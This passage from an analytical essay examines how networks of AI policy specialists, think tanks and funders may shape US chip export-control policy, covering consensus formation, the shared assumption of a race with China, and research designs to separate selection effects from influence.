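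People who talk constantly can also come to agree without any reward for doing so. Suppose five analysts rate the value of chip controls at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 out of 10. If each then moves halfway towards the average of 5, the scores become 2.5, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 7.5. The average is the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores has halved. An official who consults all five might mistake these scores for independent judgments that happen to be close. Whether AI specialists influence each other this much is unknown, and Cerny and Truex's interviews suggest that people adjust their wording more readily than their beliefs.

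### What close ties are good for

Government needed people like Buchanan, who understood how much AI depended on chips and knew who controlled the supply. A department that hired nobody with outside ties would have had to learn this slowly or buy the advice from companies that sell chips.

Colleagues who have worked together can also reach decisions faster than strangers because they know whose technical judgment to trust. Speed mattered because Buchanan thought the opportunity to use export controls was probably closing. Matheny had worked for both the Obama and the first Trump administrations, so he could tell Congress that their AI strategies had more in common than most people supposed.

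Acting quickly has drawbacks, though. Matheny had recommended that the United States act with its allies, but the first package in October 2022 was unilateral. Paul Triolo complains in The Cairo Review that it dragged Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the technology contest with China. The decision to act alone is also evidence against the idea that CSET's alumni simply turned the centre's advice into law.

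Rival networks can correct some of each other's mistakes. Supporters of chip sales have reason to check a forecast of how many chips China would buy, and supporters of controls have reason to investigate smuggling that Nvidia is reluctant to discuss. Officials who hear from both are better informed than they would be with only independent advisers who knew nothing about chips.

### When both networks accept the race

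That check works only where the two sides disagree. Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to stay ahead of China, so neither gains much by asking whether an agreement on mutual limits would serve Americans better. A hearing with one witness from each side would look balanced but leave that question out. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees saw the same pattern in the debate over Taiwan, where people argue about the size of an arms package but not about whether to defend the island.

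Anthropic and Nvidia both accept the race, but in somewhat different ways. Anthropic reportedly wants to use some of the American lead to slow down, so unlike Nvidia it has a reason to care about limits. It would still want the lead first, and Beijing may see little difference between a rival that intends to race and one that promises to slow down after winning.

A shared assumption can also be correct. Officials may have considered cooperating with China instead of racing it, and decided that China would cheat or that neither country could check what the other was training. If so, cooperation is missing from the debate for good reasons, and discussing it further would add little. But the public record contains many arguments about chips and few signs that senior officials have examined cooperation as closely.

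Porter's proposed remedy would not require breaking up either network. He wants the government to assign teams to argue against its basic strategy, and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to write a "shadow" version based on different assumptions. Without hiring anyone who opposes the race, officials could apply this to AI by having one team draft the best agreement it could devise with China while another looked for ways to cheat on it.

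### Data that would separate the explanations

Horizon could run the best test of whether the network selects people who already agree or changes their views, because it already scores applicants without knowing their names. Researchers would ask applicants about chip controls and racing before the programme chose anyone, and again two years later. They would compare fellows who only just earned a place with applicants who narrowly missed one.

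If support for tight controls rose from 60% to 75% among those fellows and from 58% to 70% among the near misses, the fellows would have moved 15 points and the near misses 12. The fellowship might then account for three points, and events that affected everyone for the other 12. But Horizon's largest class has 35 fellows, and three points among 35 people is about one person, so the study would have to combine many classes. To measure selection, researchers would also need to know the views of similar specialists who never applied and of applicants whom Horizon turned down early.

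For think tanks, the most useful records are the proposals that funders rejected. If Coefficient Giving turned down sceptics of export controls as often as equally qualified supporters, it would seem unlikely that the foundation chose grantees for their views on the controls. Nvidia and other corporate donors could release the same information. Researchers could also score each think tank's publications on chips and on racing before and after a large grant, and compare them with those from think tanks that received no such grant.

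CSET may soon provide a natural experiment, because Coefficient Giving was not among its donors in 2025. If the foundation has stopped giving and the centre's work changes while similar centres' work does not, the money probably influenced what the centre produced. If the same researchers keep reaching the same conclusions under new funders, that would suggest the foundation mainly chose people who already held those views.

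None of these studies would show what officials heard. To find that out, researchers would need visitor logs, witness lists and the memos that staff wrote before each decision, and would have to count how many offered an alternative to racing.
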